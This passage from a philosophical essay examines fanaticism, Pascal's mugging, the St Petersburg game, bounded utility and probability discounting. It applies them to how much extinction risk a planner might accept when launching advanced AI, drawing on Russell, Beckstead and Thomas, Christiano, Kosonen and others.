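Russell repairs the argument by replacing Negative Reflection with a version of the Sure Thing Principle. This version says that if two options are equally good whenever some event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on how good they are when it does. It implies fanaticism about gains or about losses when combined with stochastic dominance, Background Independence, Compensation for both gains and losses, and a modest assumption that simple gambles are comparable.

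Someone who wants to avoid both kinds of fanaticism can reject Background Independence because they care about the universe as a whole. They can also reject the Sure Thing Principle, as theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes do, or deny that all simple gambles are comparable.

Russell doesn't choose between these options and thinks it's too early to be confident in any of them. Barrett is more willing to reject fanaticism. *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some arguments for fanaticism work only against implausible versions of the opposing view, while others raise problems that fanatics also face. Tarsney takes a middle position, holding that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite.

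These arguments show that a bounded utility function has strange consequences, but not that fanaticism has fewer, because the general principles that make fanaticism attractive count against it in cases with infinitely many possible outcomes.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case against fanaticism comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. Multiplying this number by almost any probability that the stranger is telling the truth gives an enormous expected loss.

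*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with a promise instead of a threat. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however large. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

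A ceiling on utility would give Pascal a reason to refuse the offer. If no life could be worth more than a million happy days, the offer's expected value would be at most one ten-billionth of a happy day.

Fanatics can also defend themselves by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. Pascal does this early in the story, when he gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance of 2,000 times. The economist Robin Hanson also suggested giving such claims a low initial probability, in an October 2007 comment cited by an archived Wikipedia article on *Pascal's mugging*. Bostrom's mugger gets around this defense by asking for a single probability that covers every promise before naming the prize, and Pascal mistakenly agrees.

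The defense works only if Pascal's belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Suppose he gives a one in 10^16 chance to a promise of 10^15 days, and his belief falls tenfold each time the promise grows a hundredfold. The first offer is worth a tenth of a day in expectation, so he refuses. But a promise of 10^19 days has a probability of one in 10^18 and is worth ten days, so he hands over his wallet.

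Yudkowsky doubted that ordinary standards of evidence lower a claim's probability this fast. A common approach gives higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses, meaning those that shorter computer programs can describe. But a very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the size of the threat barely lowers its probability. One could also penalise hypotheses that need a huge amount of computation, but that would count against distant galaxies too. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such rules would let tiny differences between tiny probabilities control its actions, and he had no solution that satisfied him.

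In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes ignoring outlandish possibilities, but not those that are merely improbable. A possibility is outlandish if it could happen only on accounts of the world that one hardly believes at all. One example is magic that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension. Snow at dawn in Los Angeles on a particular day is improbable but not outlandish, so if a warlord asked for some pocket change and promised to release medicine for millions of children if it snowed then, the bet would still be worth taking.

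These defenses explain how a fanatic can refuse to pay the mugger, but they don't make fanaticism itself more plausible. Fanatics must still give up any guaranteed good for a one in 10^100 chance of a big enough prize if they are confident of the odds, as they would be with a fair lottery.

### Doubting the promised benefits of AI

AI companies, like the mugger, gain from promising large benefits and can make a larger promise as easily as a smaller one. But the evidence for some of these benefits doesn't depend on anyone's word. A 55-fold rise in consumption, for example, would be no larger than the gap that already exists between countries, so there is no reason to lower its probability in strict proportion to its size. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is more doubtful, because it would require people to keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for centuries, which nobody has done. Infinite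 consumption is far more doubtful, since it would require unlimited resources or unlimited ways to benefit from finite ones.

How much these doubts matter depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, a million-fold rise in consumption adds only 0.14 to the expected utility of success if a person gives it a 1% chance, while a tenfold rise adds 1.15 if they give it a 50% chance. Exaggerated promises therefore have little influence unless they are extremely large, and the case for taking a risk rests mainly on the modest claims.

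For a total utilitarian who counts future lives, exaggeration matters much more. A 1% chance of a million-fold larger population is worth 10,000 times as much as the present population. Disbelief is also harder to justify, because astronomers have observed the stars that such a population might use. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger therefore appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and realistic probabilities of affecting it, instead of magic.

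However, as in *Astronomical Waste*, a vast future is a reason to launch superintelligence only if launching makes that future more likely. A fanatic who cares only about settling the galaxy, and who thinks humanity has an 80% chance of doing so without superintelligence, should decline a launch with a 30% risk of extinction, however large that future would be, because launching would lower the chance to at most 70%.

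## Paradoxes of unbounded utility

Fanatics may be willing to accept strange conclusions about tiny probabilities, and a strange view can still be consistent. Gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes are a worse problem for them, because anyone with unbounded utility who tries to rank all of these gambles has to break rules of choice that are very hard to deny.

### The St Petersburg game

The best-known example is the St Petersburg game, which Russell used to argue against Separability. In its standard form, the prize starts at 2 units of utility and doubles each time a fair coin lands tails, and the player collects it at the first heads.

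Each result adds 1 to the expected utility: 1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, then 1/8 × 8, and so on. A shortened game that gives nothing if the first ten flips are all tails is worth 10, and one that allows a million flips is worth a million. The full game is better than every shortened game, so it is worth more than any finite amount. Yet it gives only 2 or 4 units three times out of four, and 1,024 or more only once in 512 plays.

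The original game paid money, and its expected utility is finite under a curved utility function such as the logarithm. If the game multiplies consumption by 2, 4, 8 and so on, a planner with Jones's logarithmic function values it as much as a guaranteed fourfold rise. But the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that, for any unbounded utility function, large enough prizes make the expected utility infinite again. For the logarithm, the game has to multiply consumption by about 7, 55, 3,000, 9 million and so on, which adds 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of utility. If an AI offered this game to the people who survived its launch, the logarithmic planner would launch at any extinction risk below 100%. A planner with γ = 2 would value the same game as much as a guaranteed 14-fold rise in consumption and accept a risk of at most 13.4%.

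### A gamble better than all its outcomes

Giving up expected utility theory doesn't remove the problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical ranking allows a game of this kind. Fanaticism implies that a 1/2 chance of some larger number of happy lives is better than one happy life for certain. It also implies that a 1/4 chance of some still larger number is better than the previous number for certain, and so on, with the chance halving each time. For someone who simply maximises the expected number of lives, the numbers could begin 3, 13, 105, 1,681. The game pays the first number with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, and so on.

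This game is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of 13 lives and otherwise nothing, because it never gives fewer lives and sometimes gives more. It is therefore better than 3 lives for certain. The same reasoning applied to each later prize shows that the game is better than 13 lives for certain, better than 105, and so on, so it is better than every outcome it can produce.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that this conflicts with two plausible principles. Outcome-outcome dominance means that if one prospect turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good. Prospect-outcome dominance means that if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than that other prospect. The reasoning about the 13 lives used the first principle. The second then implies that the game is better than itself. A fanatic with transitive preferences must reject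 one principle, while the timid theories that Beckstead and Thomas survey can keep both.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give an example of how this affects a person's choices. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays in dollars. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same odds, and to add $100. The trip to meet the stranger costs $50, which seems well worth it. But just before the swap, Lin learns that the stranger's game has paid $16. She values her own unplayed ticket above any finite sum, so she keeps it instead of taking the $116, and loses the $50 she spent on the trip.

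Lin would have done the same if the stranger's game had paid a billion dollars. So she was bound from the start to end up with her original ticket and $50 less than if she had stayed at home. She could foresee this and not go, but she still loses money in a variant of the story in which the stranger plans to visit her. He will tell her the result of her own game and offer to swap tickets for a fee of $100. Lin knows that she will agree to the swap whatever the result is, so she pays $50 to cancel the visit. She would have done better to let the stranger come and then refuse the swap. She could also make a plan in advance and stick to it, but Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, since Lin would then ignore her own preferences at every later choice.

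Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose the possible answers to a question can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on, perhaps without end. Under this principle, if one option is better than another given each answer, it must be better overall. Given any result of the stranger's game, Lin prefers her own ticket, and given any result of her own game, she prefers the stranger's. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

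When there are finitely many answers, this is the ordinary Sure Thing Principle, a standard part of expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for the finite version, such as that one shouldn't pay to avoid information, support the infinite version just as well. People who reject the finite version can reject both, but they lose much of the case for maximising expected utility. Even so, Russell and Isaacs say they aren't sure what to think. It seems reasonable to prefer any chance of living longer, however small, to one dollar if the extra life is long enough, and these preferences lead to the same trouble as Lin's.

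### Infinite value without the paradox

Lin can't give her ticket an infinite value. The ticket always pays a finite sum, so anything worth more than every finite sum is also worth more than the ticket. She can't give it a finite value either, because it is worth more than every finite sum.

Russell and Isaacs show that the countable principle rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline. But it allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. In their example, Maggie thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She always picks the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences never lead to losses like Lin's.

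The same structure allows both extremes in the AI choice. Someone who ranks prospects first by the chance that humanity survives would accept no extra extinction risk for any amount of wealth. Someone who ranks them first by the chance of reaching paradise would accept any risk below 100% if only a launch could bring paradise. The countable principle therefore rules out value that keeps doubling through finite levels, but it doesn't imply that there are risks no reward can justify.

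### Christiano's impossibility results

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) derives a contradiction without assuming that preferences are transitive or that a person can compare every pair of prospects. The proof requires a series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, such as 1, 3, 7 and 15 happy lives. The table describes a lottery over these outcomes and how replacing each outcome with a coin flip improves it.

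| Happy lives | Probability | Replace with a fair coin flip between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 and 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 and 7 |
| 7 | 1/16 | 0 and 15 |
| and so on | | |

Each replacement is better than the outcome it replaces. For example, a coin flip between 0 and 7 lives replaces 3 lives and gives 3.5 on average. Yet the new lottery is the same as the old one. Every flip has a 1/2 chance of giving 0 lives, so the probability of 0 is still 1/2. The probability of 1 life is half the old probability of 0, or 1/4, and the probability of 3 lives is half the old probability of 1, or 1/8. The principle that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole therefore implies that this lottery is better than itself.

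Unlimited harms lead to a worse contradiction. Suppose a launch has a 1/2 chance of an outcome worth 1, a 1/4 chance of one worth −3, a 1/8 chance of 7, a 1/16 chance of −15, and so on. These outcomes contribute 1/2, −3/4, 7/8, −15/16 and so on to the expected value. If we add the contributions in pairs, starting with the first two, every pair has a negative total, so the launch seems worse than an outcome worth zero. If we instead leave the first contribution on its own and pair the rest in order, the first contribution and every pair total are positive, so the launch seems better than an outcome worth zero.

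This proof uses a very weak dominance principle. If every prospect a lottery can lead to is better than a given outcome, the lottery is better than that outcome, and if every prospect is worse, the lottery is worse. Someone whose utility is unbounded both above and below must either reject this principle or refuse to rank such a launch.

Christiano considers several responses to these paradoxes and dislikes all of them. Ignoring small probabilities violates dominance even for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, because combining lotteries can push the probability of an important outcome below the threshold. Christiano suggests that people committed to unbounded utility should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, though he later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance. Without probabilities, the question of how much extinction risk to accept would have to be formulated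 completely differently.

### Why some axioms force utility to be bounded

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow unbounded utility if they apply only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Someone who ranks all such gambles by the expected number of lives satisfies every axiom, and doesn't have to rank the St Petersburg game because it has infinitely many possible outcomes.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published axioms that derive a person's probabilities as well as their utilities from preferences among acts. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the axioms require the person to rank all acts, including those with infinitely many consequences. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Peter Fishburn and Savage later discovered that the axioms imply that utility is bounded,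 which Savage had not foreseen. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, devotes a section to this result.

Suppose utility has no ceiling. Let G be an act with the payoffs of a St Petersburg game, and let G+ be the same act with one payoff improved. The Sure Thing Principle implies that G+ is better than G, because the two acts differ only in that payoff. But Savage's seventh axiom, P7, implies that one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as each of the other's possible consequences. G is better than any single consequence of G+, so it must be at least as good as G+, which contradicts the first result. Utility must therefore have a ceiling. The same argument, applied to acts with unlimited losses, shows that it must also have a floor.

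People often blame this result on P7, which closely resembles prospect-outcome dominance, and on P6, which lets a person divide the possible states into events as improbable as they like. Wakker instead blames completeness, the requirement to rank every act. He proves a version of Savage's theorem that relaxes only this requirement and allows unbounded utility, as long as the person ranks only acts with finite expected utility. The essay *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms in a similar way. Its axioms admit the St Petersburg game as a "second-class" act with infinite utility, but exclude games whose payoffs alternate between gains and losses.

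Wakker's diagnosis is persuasive because few people have firm opinions about how to rank all possible acts. Savage's axioms show only that unbounded utility is incompatible with a complete and well-behaved ranking of all those acts. Even a convincing proof that utility is bounded wouldn't establish how high the bound is. A person whose utility function has γ = 1.01 would avoid every paradox about unlimited gains but, for realistic rewards, would take nearly the same risks as someone with logarithmic utility.

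### Infinity obsession

Some possible rewards are infinite, such as a happy future that never ends. Beckstead and Thomas define infinity obsession as the view that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any finite good for certain. Fanaticism leads to this view. A fanatic about years of life prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan to 100 more years for certain. An endless life is better than any finite one, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of an endless life is also better than the 100 years. The same reasoning works for any finite good and any probability above zero.

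Under a version of the Sure Thing Principle, finite outcomes matter only for breaking ties. Suppose one AI policy has a 2-in-a-trillion chance of bringing an endless future and otherwise kills everyone. Another has a 1-in-a-trillion chance of bringing an endless future and otherwise brings a billion good years. A planner who is infinity-obsessed in this way chooses the first.

A tiny credence in an endless future could therefore settle every decision about AI, though not always in favor of launching. If launching offers the only chance of an endless future, the planner launches at any risk below 100%. If waiting makes an endless future even slightly more likely, the planner waits, however large the finite reward from launching now.

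Nobody knows whether a given decision raises or lowers the chance of an endless future by one part in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas worry that infinity obsession would leave people unable to decide anything. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe a related problem in which the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined. If we record every infinite total simply as "infinity", a 1% chance of an endless future is worth as much as a 99% chance.

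Beckstead and Thomas give a partial answer: flourishing descendants would be best placed to achieve infinite value, if it is possible at all. Protecting humanity's long-term future may therefore be the best policy whether or not infinite payoffs count. But counting them would still distort people's reasons for acting. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking would be to live until someone discovers how to live forever, and the suffering that lung cancer causes would hardly matter.

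The two goals could also conflict. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If they were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend nearly everything searching for it instead of building a utopia, and never become certain enough to stop. With AI, the goals could conflict much sooner, because a launch might raise the chance of an endless future but lower the chance of a merely long one.

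### Blaming the infinite gambles

The contradictions all depend on gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, so a defender of unbounded value can argue that the gambles are the problem. Some commenters on Christiano's post do this, arguing that unbounded utility is harmless as long as very good and very bad outcomes are improbable enough to keep expected utility finite.

Whether this works for a future of unknown size depends on how quickly the probability falls as the size increases. In the table, value is proportional to the number of future lives, and size 1 is the smallest future that survivors could have. Each row assumes a different drop in the probability of reaching a given size each time that size rises tenfold. The middle columns give the expected size with no physical limit, a limit of 10^30, and a limit of 10^32. When there is a limit, the probability of anything larger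 is moved to the limit. The last column gives the risk cutoff for a launch that would raise the limit from 10^30 to 10^32.

| Fall in probability per tenfold rise in size | No limit | Limit of 10^30 | Limit of 10^32 | Cutoff for launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2 | 2 | 2 | almost 0% |
| 10-fold | infinite | 70 | 75 | 6% |
| 3.2-fold | infinite | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 90% |

The commenters are right about the top row, where the future could be any size but its expected size is only 2. In the other rows, the future is itself a St Petersburg gamble. Present-day evidence does little to help us choose between the rows, because it concerns a world vastly smaller than these futures.

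There is some reason to worry about the lower rows. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proves that if an agent gives some probability to every computable environment and has unbounded utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. He concedes that one of his assumptions may not be very plausible. The problem resembles Pascal's mugging, where probabilities also fall too slowly to offset the growing prizes. Christiano thinks realistic beliefs about the number of future happy people already have this feature.

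One could lower the probability of any hypothesis in which a single decision affects a vast number of people. Christiano replies that this might make it unlikely that one's own choice is so important, but it would not make it unlikely that the universe contains so many people. One could also allow only finitely many outcomes in each decision. But a child might face any of infinitely many decisions later in life, so the child's parents would be choosing between gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

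Extended theories of expected utility can rank some infinite gambles. Beckstead and Thomas mention Mark Colyvan's "Petrograd" game, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game. Both have infinite expected utility, but the expected difference between them is exactly 1, so a theory that compares differences can rank Petrograd higher. This works because the two games depend on the same coin flips. With two separate games, like Lin's ticket and the stranger's, the expected difference is undefined. Launching and declining are more like separate games, since they could lead to very different futures. Lin can avoid her loss by treating the two tickets as incomparable, but a planner who does the same with launching and declining still has no answer about whether to launch.

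Real stakes may be finite. One commenter on Christiano's post suggests that physics limits how much information can exist in the part of the universe we can affect before its heat death. There would then be only a finite number of possible outcomes. One of these would be the best, so utility would have a maximum and the contradictions would disappear.

But the ceiling would be far too high to make anyone cautious, and decisions could depend heavily on how high it is. In the bottom row of the table, raising the physical limit a hundredfold justifies a 90% risk of extinction, while in the top row it justifies almost none. The physics could also be wrong. Beckstead and Thomas think present cosmology doesn't rule out infinite payoffs. In the lower two rows, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the future has no size limit makes the future's expected value infinite again.

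## Objections to bounded utility, and the alternatives

A ceiling on utility avoids the paradoxes of infinite gambles. But if it limits only each person's utility, as in Jones's models, a growing population can still justify extreme risks. Ruling this out requires a ceiling on the total value of the world. Most objections to bounded utility are about that kind of ceiling.

### Refusing huge gains near the ceiling

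A planner whose utility is close to its upper bound refuses even the most generous of the devil's trades. This seems reasonable when the gain is in consumption. With γ = 2, a society 1,000 times as rich as today's would refuse a 1-in-5,000 risk of extinction for any amount of further wealth. Refusing is harder to accept when the gain is in lives.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An upgraded raffle saves 10,000 lives in 99% of wins, but the machinery fails in the other 1% and only 999 are saved. The next upgrade saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the machinery fails, and so on. Each upgrade saves ten times as many lives in almost every win and one fewer in the rest. After 1,000 upgrades, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody.

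A planner whose utility from saving x lives is 1 − e^(−x/1,000) accepts the first two upgrades and refuses the third. Saving a million lives instead of 100,000 adds less than 10^(−43) to the utility of a win, which is too little to make up for losing one life in the rare failures. The refusal looks perverse, and the usual defense of timidity, that one shouldn't gamble with a sure thing, doesn't apply because a win in the original raffle was already unlikely.

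The best reply is that a higher ceiling delays these refusals until the numbers are so large that intuition is a poor guide. If the planner's utility from x lives is 1 − e^(−x/1 trillion), the first refusal comes at 100 trillion lives, more than 10,000 times the present population. However, applying this function to the world's population makes the planner much bolder about AI. Today's eight billion people provide less than 1% of the maximum utility, so the planner would accept a 99% risk of extinction for a large enough future population. A ceiling low enough to keep the planner cautious about AI also leads to strange refusals at realistic numbers of lives.

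A floor on utility has a similar effect on harms. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a coin flip that creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. A second creates vastly more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If the first gamble's outcome on heads is already near the floor, the extra lollipop makes the second gamble better. Kosonen calls this ranking ethically untenable. Dropping the floor avoids it but brings back the preference for certain extinction over a tiny chance of lasting misery.

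### Dependence on events that nobody can affect

A ceiling on total value can also make the acceptable AI risk depend on how many people live in a remote galaxy. Suppose a universe with N billion happy lives has a utility of N/(N + 10). Earth has 10 billion happy lives, a successful launch would raise this to 1,000 billion, and extinction would reduce it to zero. Nothing that happens on Earth affects the galaxy.

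| Happy lives in the galaxy | Highest acceptable extinction risk on Earth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% |
| 10 billion | 66.0% |
| 100 billion | 90.8% |
| 1,000 billion | 98.0% |

In an otherwise empty universe, the 10 billion lives on Earth provide half of the maximum possible utility. In a well-populated one they add very little, so losing them matters less compared with a chance of gaining 990 billion more. Discovering an inhabited galaxy could therefore make an unacceptable launch acceptable. A wish for conscious life to survive somewhere might explain why the first inhabited galaxy matters, but it hardly explains why the cutoff for acceptable risk should keep rising from 91% to 98% as that galaxy's population grows.

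The past matters in the same way, which can lead a planner with bounded utility to favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations also lived well, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Using the same utility function, suppose there is a 99% chance that history contains 10,000 billion happy lives and a 1% chance that it contains only 10 billion. Helping four million people slightly if the conspiracy is real has a higher expected utility than giving the same help to eight billion people if it isn't. A planner can therefore avoid fanaticism and still base decisions on unlikely scenarios.

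An exponential function, like the one in Russell's example, avoids the galaxy problem. With a utility of 1 − e^(−N/10), the cutoff is 37% in every row of the table. But only linear and exponential functions keep the cutoff constant in this way, and neither has both a ceiling and a floor. A planner who wants to ignore distant lives must therefore accept fanaticism about gains or about losses.

### Better for no one and worse for someone

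Kosonen studies a planner who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, as total utilitarians do, but applies a bounded utility function to that total when outcomes are uncertain. This planner must sometimes violate *ex ante* Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

For example, suppose the planner's utility function is W/(W + 10), where W is total wellbeing. Alice applies the same function to her own wellbeing. She must choose between a risky option and a safe one, and neither affects anyone else.

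| Wellbeing | State 1 (50% chance) | State 2 (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, risky option | 30 | 5 |
| Alice, safe option | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone else, either option | 1,000 | 0 |

The risky option is better for Alice, with an expected utility of 0.54 against 0.50 for the safe one, and makes no difference to anyone else. But the planner's expected utility is 0.66 for the risky option and 0.75 for the safe one. In state 1, other people's wellbeing has already brought the total close to the ceiling, so Alice's gain adds almost nothing. In state 2, her loss counts in full. The planner therefore chooses the safe option, even though it is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else.

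Giving Alice a different attitude to risk doesn't solve the problem. Kosonen considers a gamble with equal chances of raising or lowering her wellbeing by a fixed amount. How good this gamble is for Alice doesn't depend on how strangers are doing, so a planner who respects her interests must judge it the same way however well off the strangers are. If the planner always accepts the gamble, each further step up in total wellbeing must add at least as much utility as the last, so utility has no upper bound. If the planner always declines, each further step down must reduce utility by at least as much as the last, so utility has no lower bound.

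In the planner's defense, Alice's wellbeing in state 2 is the only good thing in that world, and someone who dreads a world without any value has a reason to protect it. But this defense is awkward for a utilitarian who thinks value consists entirely of what is good for individuals. One of the best-known arguments for utilitarianism, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, assumes that the planner respects Pareto. It shows that if individuals and the planner all maximize expected utility, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. When each person counts equally, this sum has no upper limit unless the number of people is limited.

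Jones's planner adds up individual utilities in this way, so Kosonen's objection doesn't apply, but total utility can still grow without limit as the population grows. Average utilitarianism satisfies Pareto in these cases and keeps a ceiling if each person's utility is bounded. However, Kosonen notes that it can imply that adding a few miserable people is better than adding many people whose lives are slightly good, because the miserable few may lower the average less.

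### Choosing the height of the ceiling

A critic can fairly complain that choosing a ceiling on utility decides in advance how much extinction risk is acceptable. If the present has a utility of 6 and extinction has a utility of 0, the highest acceptable risk is 14.3% with a ceiling of 7, 20% with 7.5, 50% with 12, and 90% with 60. Neither the theorems that force utility to be bounded nor present behavior gives a reason to choose one of these ceilings over another.

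A defender can reply that the ceiling just describes a person's attitude to risk. Someone who would accept at most a 20% risk of extinction for the best imaginable future has, by definition, a ceiling 25% above the utility of the present. But a ceiling derived from that 20% limit can't also justify the limit. Justifying it would take independent evidence that better futures soon stop adding value.

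### Ignoring small probabilities

Several theories try to avoid fanaticism without putting a ceiling on utility. To compare them, suppose that launching an AI has a 90% chance of a vast gain and a 10% chance of extinction. If the present has a utility of 6 and extinction has a utility of 0, an expected utility maximizer launches when success has a utility above 6.67. A planner with a utility ceiling of 7 can therefore accept this gamble if the gain is large enough.

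The oldest alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. The philosopher Monton argues that people should do this, while Smith argues only that it is permissible. Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds below which a probability would count as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion.

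None of these thresholds affects a decision about a 10% risk. A planner who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 can refuse Pascal's mugger, but still launches if success has a utility above 6.67. If utility has no ceiling, this planner would also accept a risk of extinction as high as 99.99% for a large enough prize, so the threshold provides almost no protection against a reckless AI company.

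Ignoring small probabilities can even permit reckless choices. If a launch has a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing extinction, an expected utility maximizer using Jones's value of life would launch only if it permanently raised consumption by at least 0.03%. A planner who ignores risks below Buffon's threshold would launch for one extra dollar. A company using that threshold could take this risk every day and ignore it each time, but its chance of causing extinction would be 1.8% within a year and 52% within 40 years.

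Kosonen describes the same problem for groups. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many operators each have a defense system with a tiny chance of stopping it. If they all ignore that chance, the asteroid hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. They could instead consider the group's combined chance of success, but then what one operator should do depends on how many others exist, even if those others are far away and beyond any influence. This is much like the galaxy problem for bounded utility.

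Ignoring small probabilities also conflicts with *ex ante* Pareto. In another of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys the excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so the shot seems good for everyone. But the bullet will probably hit somebody, and that chance is too large to ignore. Kosonen's result about Alice therefore gives no reason to prefer ignoring small probabilities to bounding utility.

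The philosopher Isaacs and others object that simple versions of probability discounting, which treat tiny chances as zero, violate dominance. A free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is clearly better than no ticket, but someone who treats that chance as zero must be indifferent between them. Using small probabilities to break ties solves this case, but not cases where the ticket costs a penny in some equally unlikely event and the options are otherwise nearly tied.

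The result can also depend on how finely people divide the possibilities. A 10% risk of extinction might consist of 2,000 scenarios, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance. Someone who ignored each scenario because of its low probability would conclude that the launch was safe. One solution is to group all outcomes with the same utility.

Beckstead and Thomas develop another solution, tail discounting, which orders outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends except to break ties. It handles the 2,000 scenarios correctly, because their combined probability is far larger than the ignored tail. But the threshold creates a sharp jump. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. An online *Summary* of Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* points out that, with such jumps, people would sometimes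 need impossibly precise probabilities to know which option is better.

Thresholds also lead to inconsistent plans. Suppose a planner with Buffon's threshold is offered a contract that commits them to launching an AI if two coins both land heads. The launch would bring a small gain and a 1-in-5,000 risk of extinction. Before the flips, the risk is 1 in 20,000, so the planner ignores it and signs. If both coins land heads, the risk rises to 1 in 5,000, which is too large to ignore, and the planner would pay to cancel the contract. Kosonen shows how to turn such reversals into sure losses and considers this perhaps the hardest problem for theories that ignore small probabilities.

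### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory represents caution by transforming the probabilities with a risk function r, rather than by changing the utility function. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse outcome plus r(p) times the difference between the two utilities, where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 90% chance of the better outcome counts as only 81%.

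If extinction has a utility of zero, launching at a 10% risk is worth 0.81 × U_win to a planner with this second function, so launching is justified only if U_win is above 7.41. The table compares the results for this gamble under each theory, and the highest extinction risk that a large enough reward could justify.

| Theory | Utility that success needs at a 10% risk | Limit on acceptable risk |
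|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, no ceiling | 6.67 | 100% |
| Expected utility, ceiling of 7 | 6.67 | 14.3% |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, no ceiling | 6.67 | 99.99% |
| Risk-weighted with r(p) = p², no ceiling | 7.41 | 100% |
| Risk-weighted with r(p) = p², ceiling of 7 | 7.41 (impossible) | 7.4% |

Risk weighting makes a large difference for realistic rewards. With Jones's logarithmic function, it lowers the cutoff for a 55-fold rise in consumption from 40% to 23%. But as Beckstead and Thomas point out, the theory doesn't avoid fanaticism. A small chance of success still has a positive weight, so a large enough utility can always make up for the low probability. Only a ceiling on utility prevents this, and in Buchak's theory the ceiling has to be a limit on how good outcomes can be, because the risk function already represents aversion to risk.

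The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has applied this theory to human extinction and found that an extremely cautious planner can prefer extinction, because survival might lead to a future that is even worse. Suppose survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth zero. With r(p) = p², survival is worth 62. With the more cautious function r(p) = p⁷, it is worth about −4, so the planner prefers extinction.

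If not launching leaves that 10% chance of a terrible future in place, this very cautious planner won't count a risk of extinction as a reason against launching. Risk aversion therefore favors restraint with AI only if extinction is close to the worst possible outcome.

### Small changes in large risks

A developer or government can often give up a guaranteed benefit to reduce a substantial risk slightly, for example from 10% to 9.9999%. Tail discounting gives this reduction its full weight because both probabilities are far above the threshold. If the value of the future has no limit, a large enough future would justify giving up almost any fixed benefit for the reduction.

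A ceiling on utility doesn't rule out such choices either. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of surviving to enjoy a million times today's consumption. A planner with γ = 2 would rather reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten million than double everyone's consumption for certain. Survivors would already be so close to the ceiling that doubling their consumption would add almost no utility.

General anti-fanaticism is the thesis that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are. Tarsney (2023) proves in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that this thesis leads to cyclic preferences.

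The next example uses a 25% shift to keep the table short. The four states are equally likely, and the numbers are how many additional good years everyone gets.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
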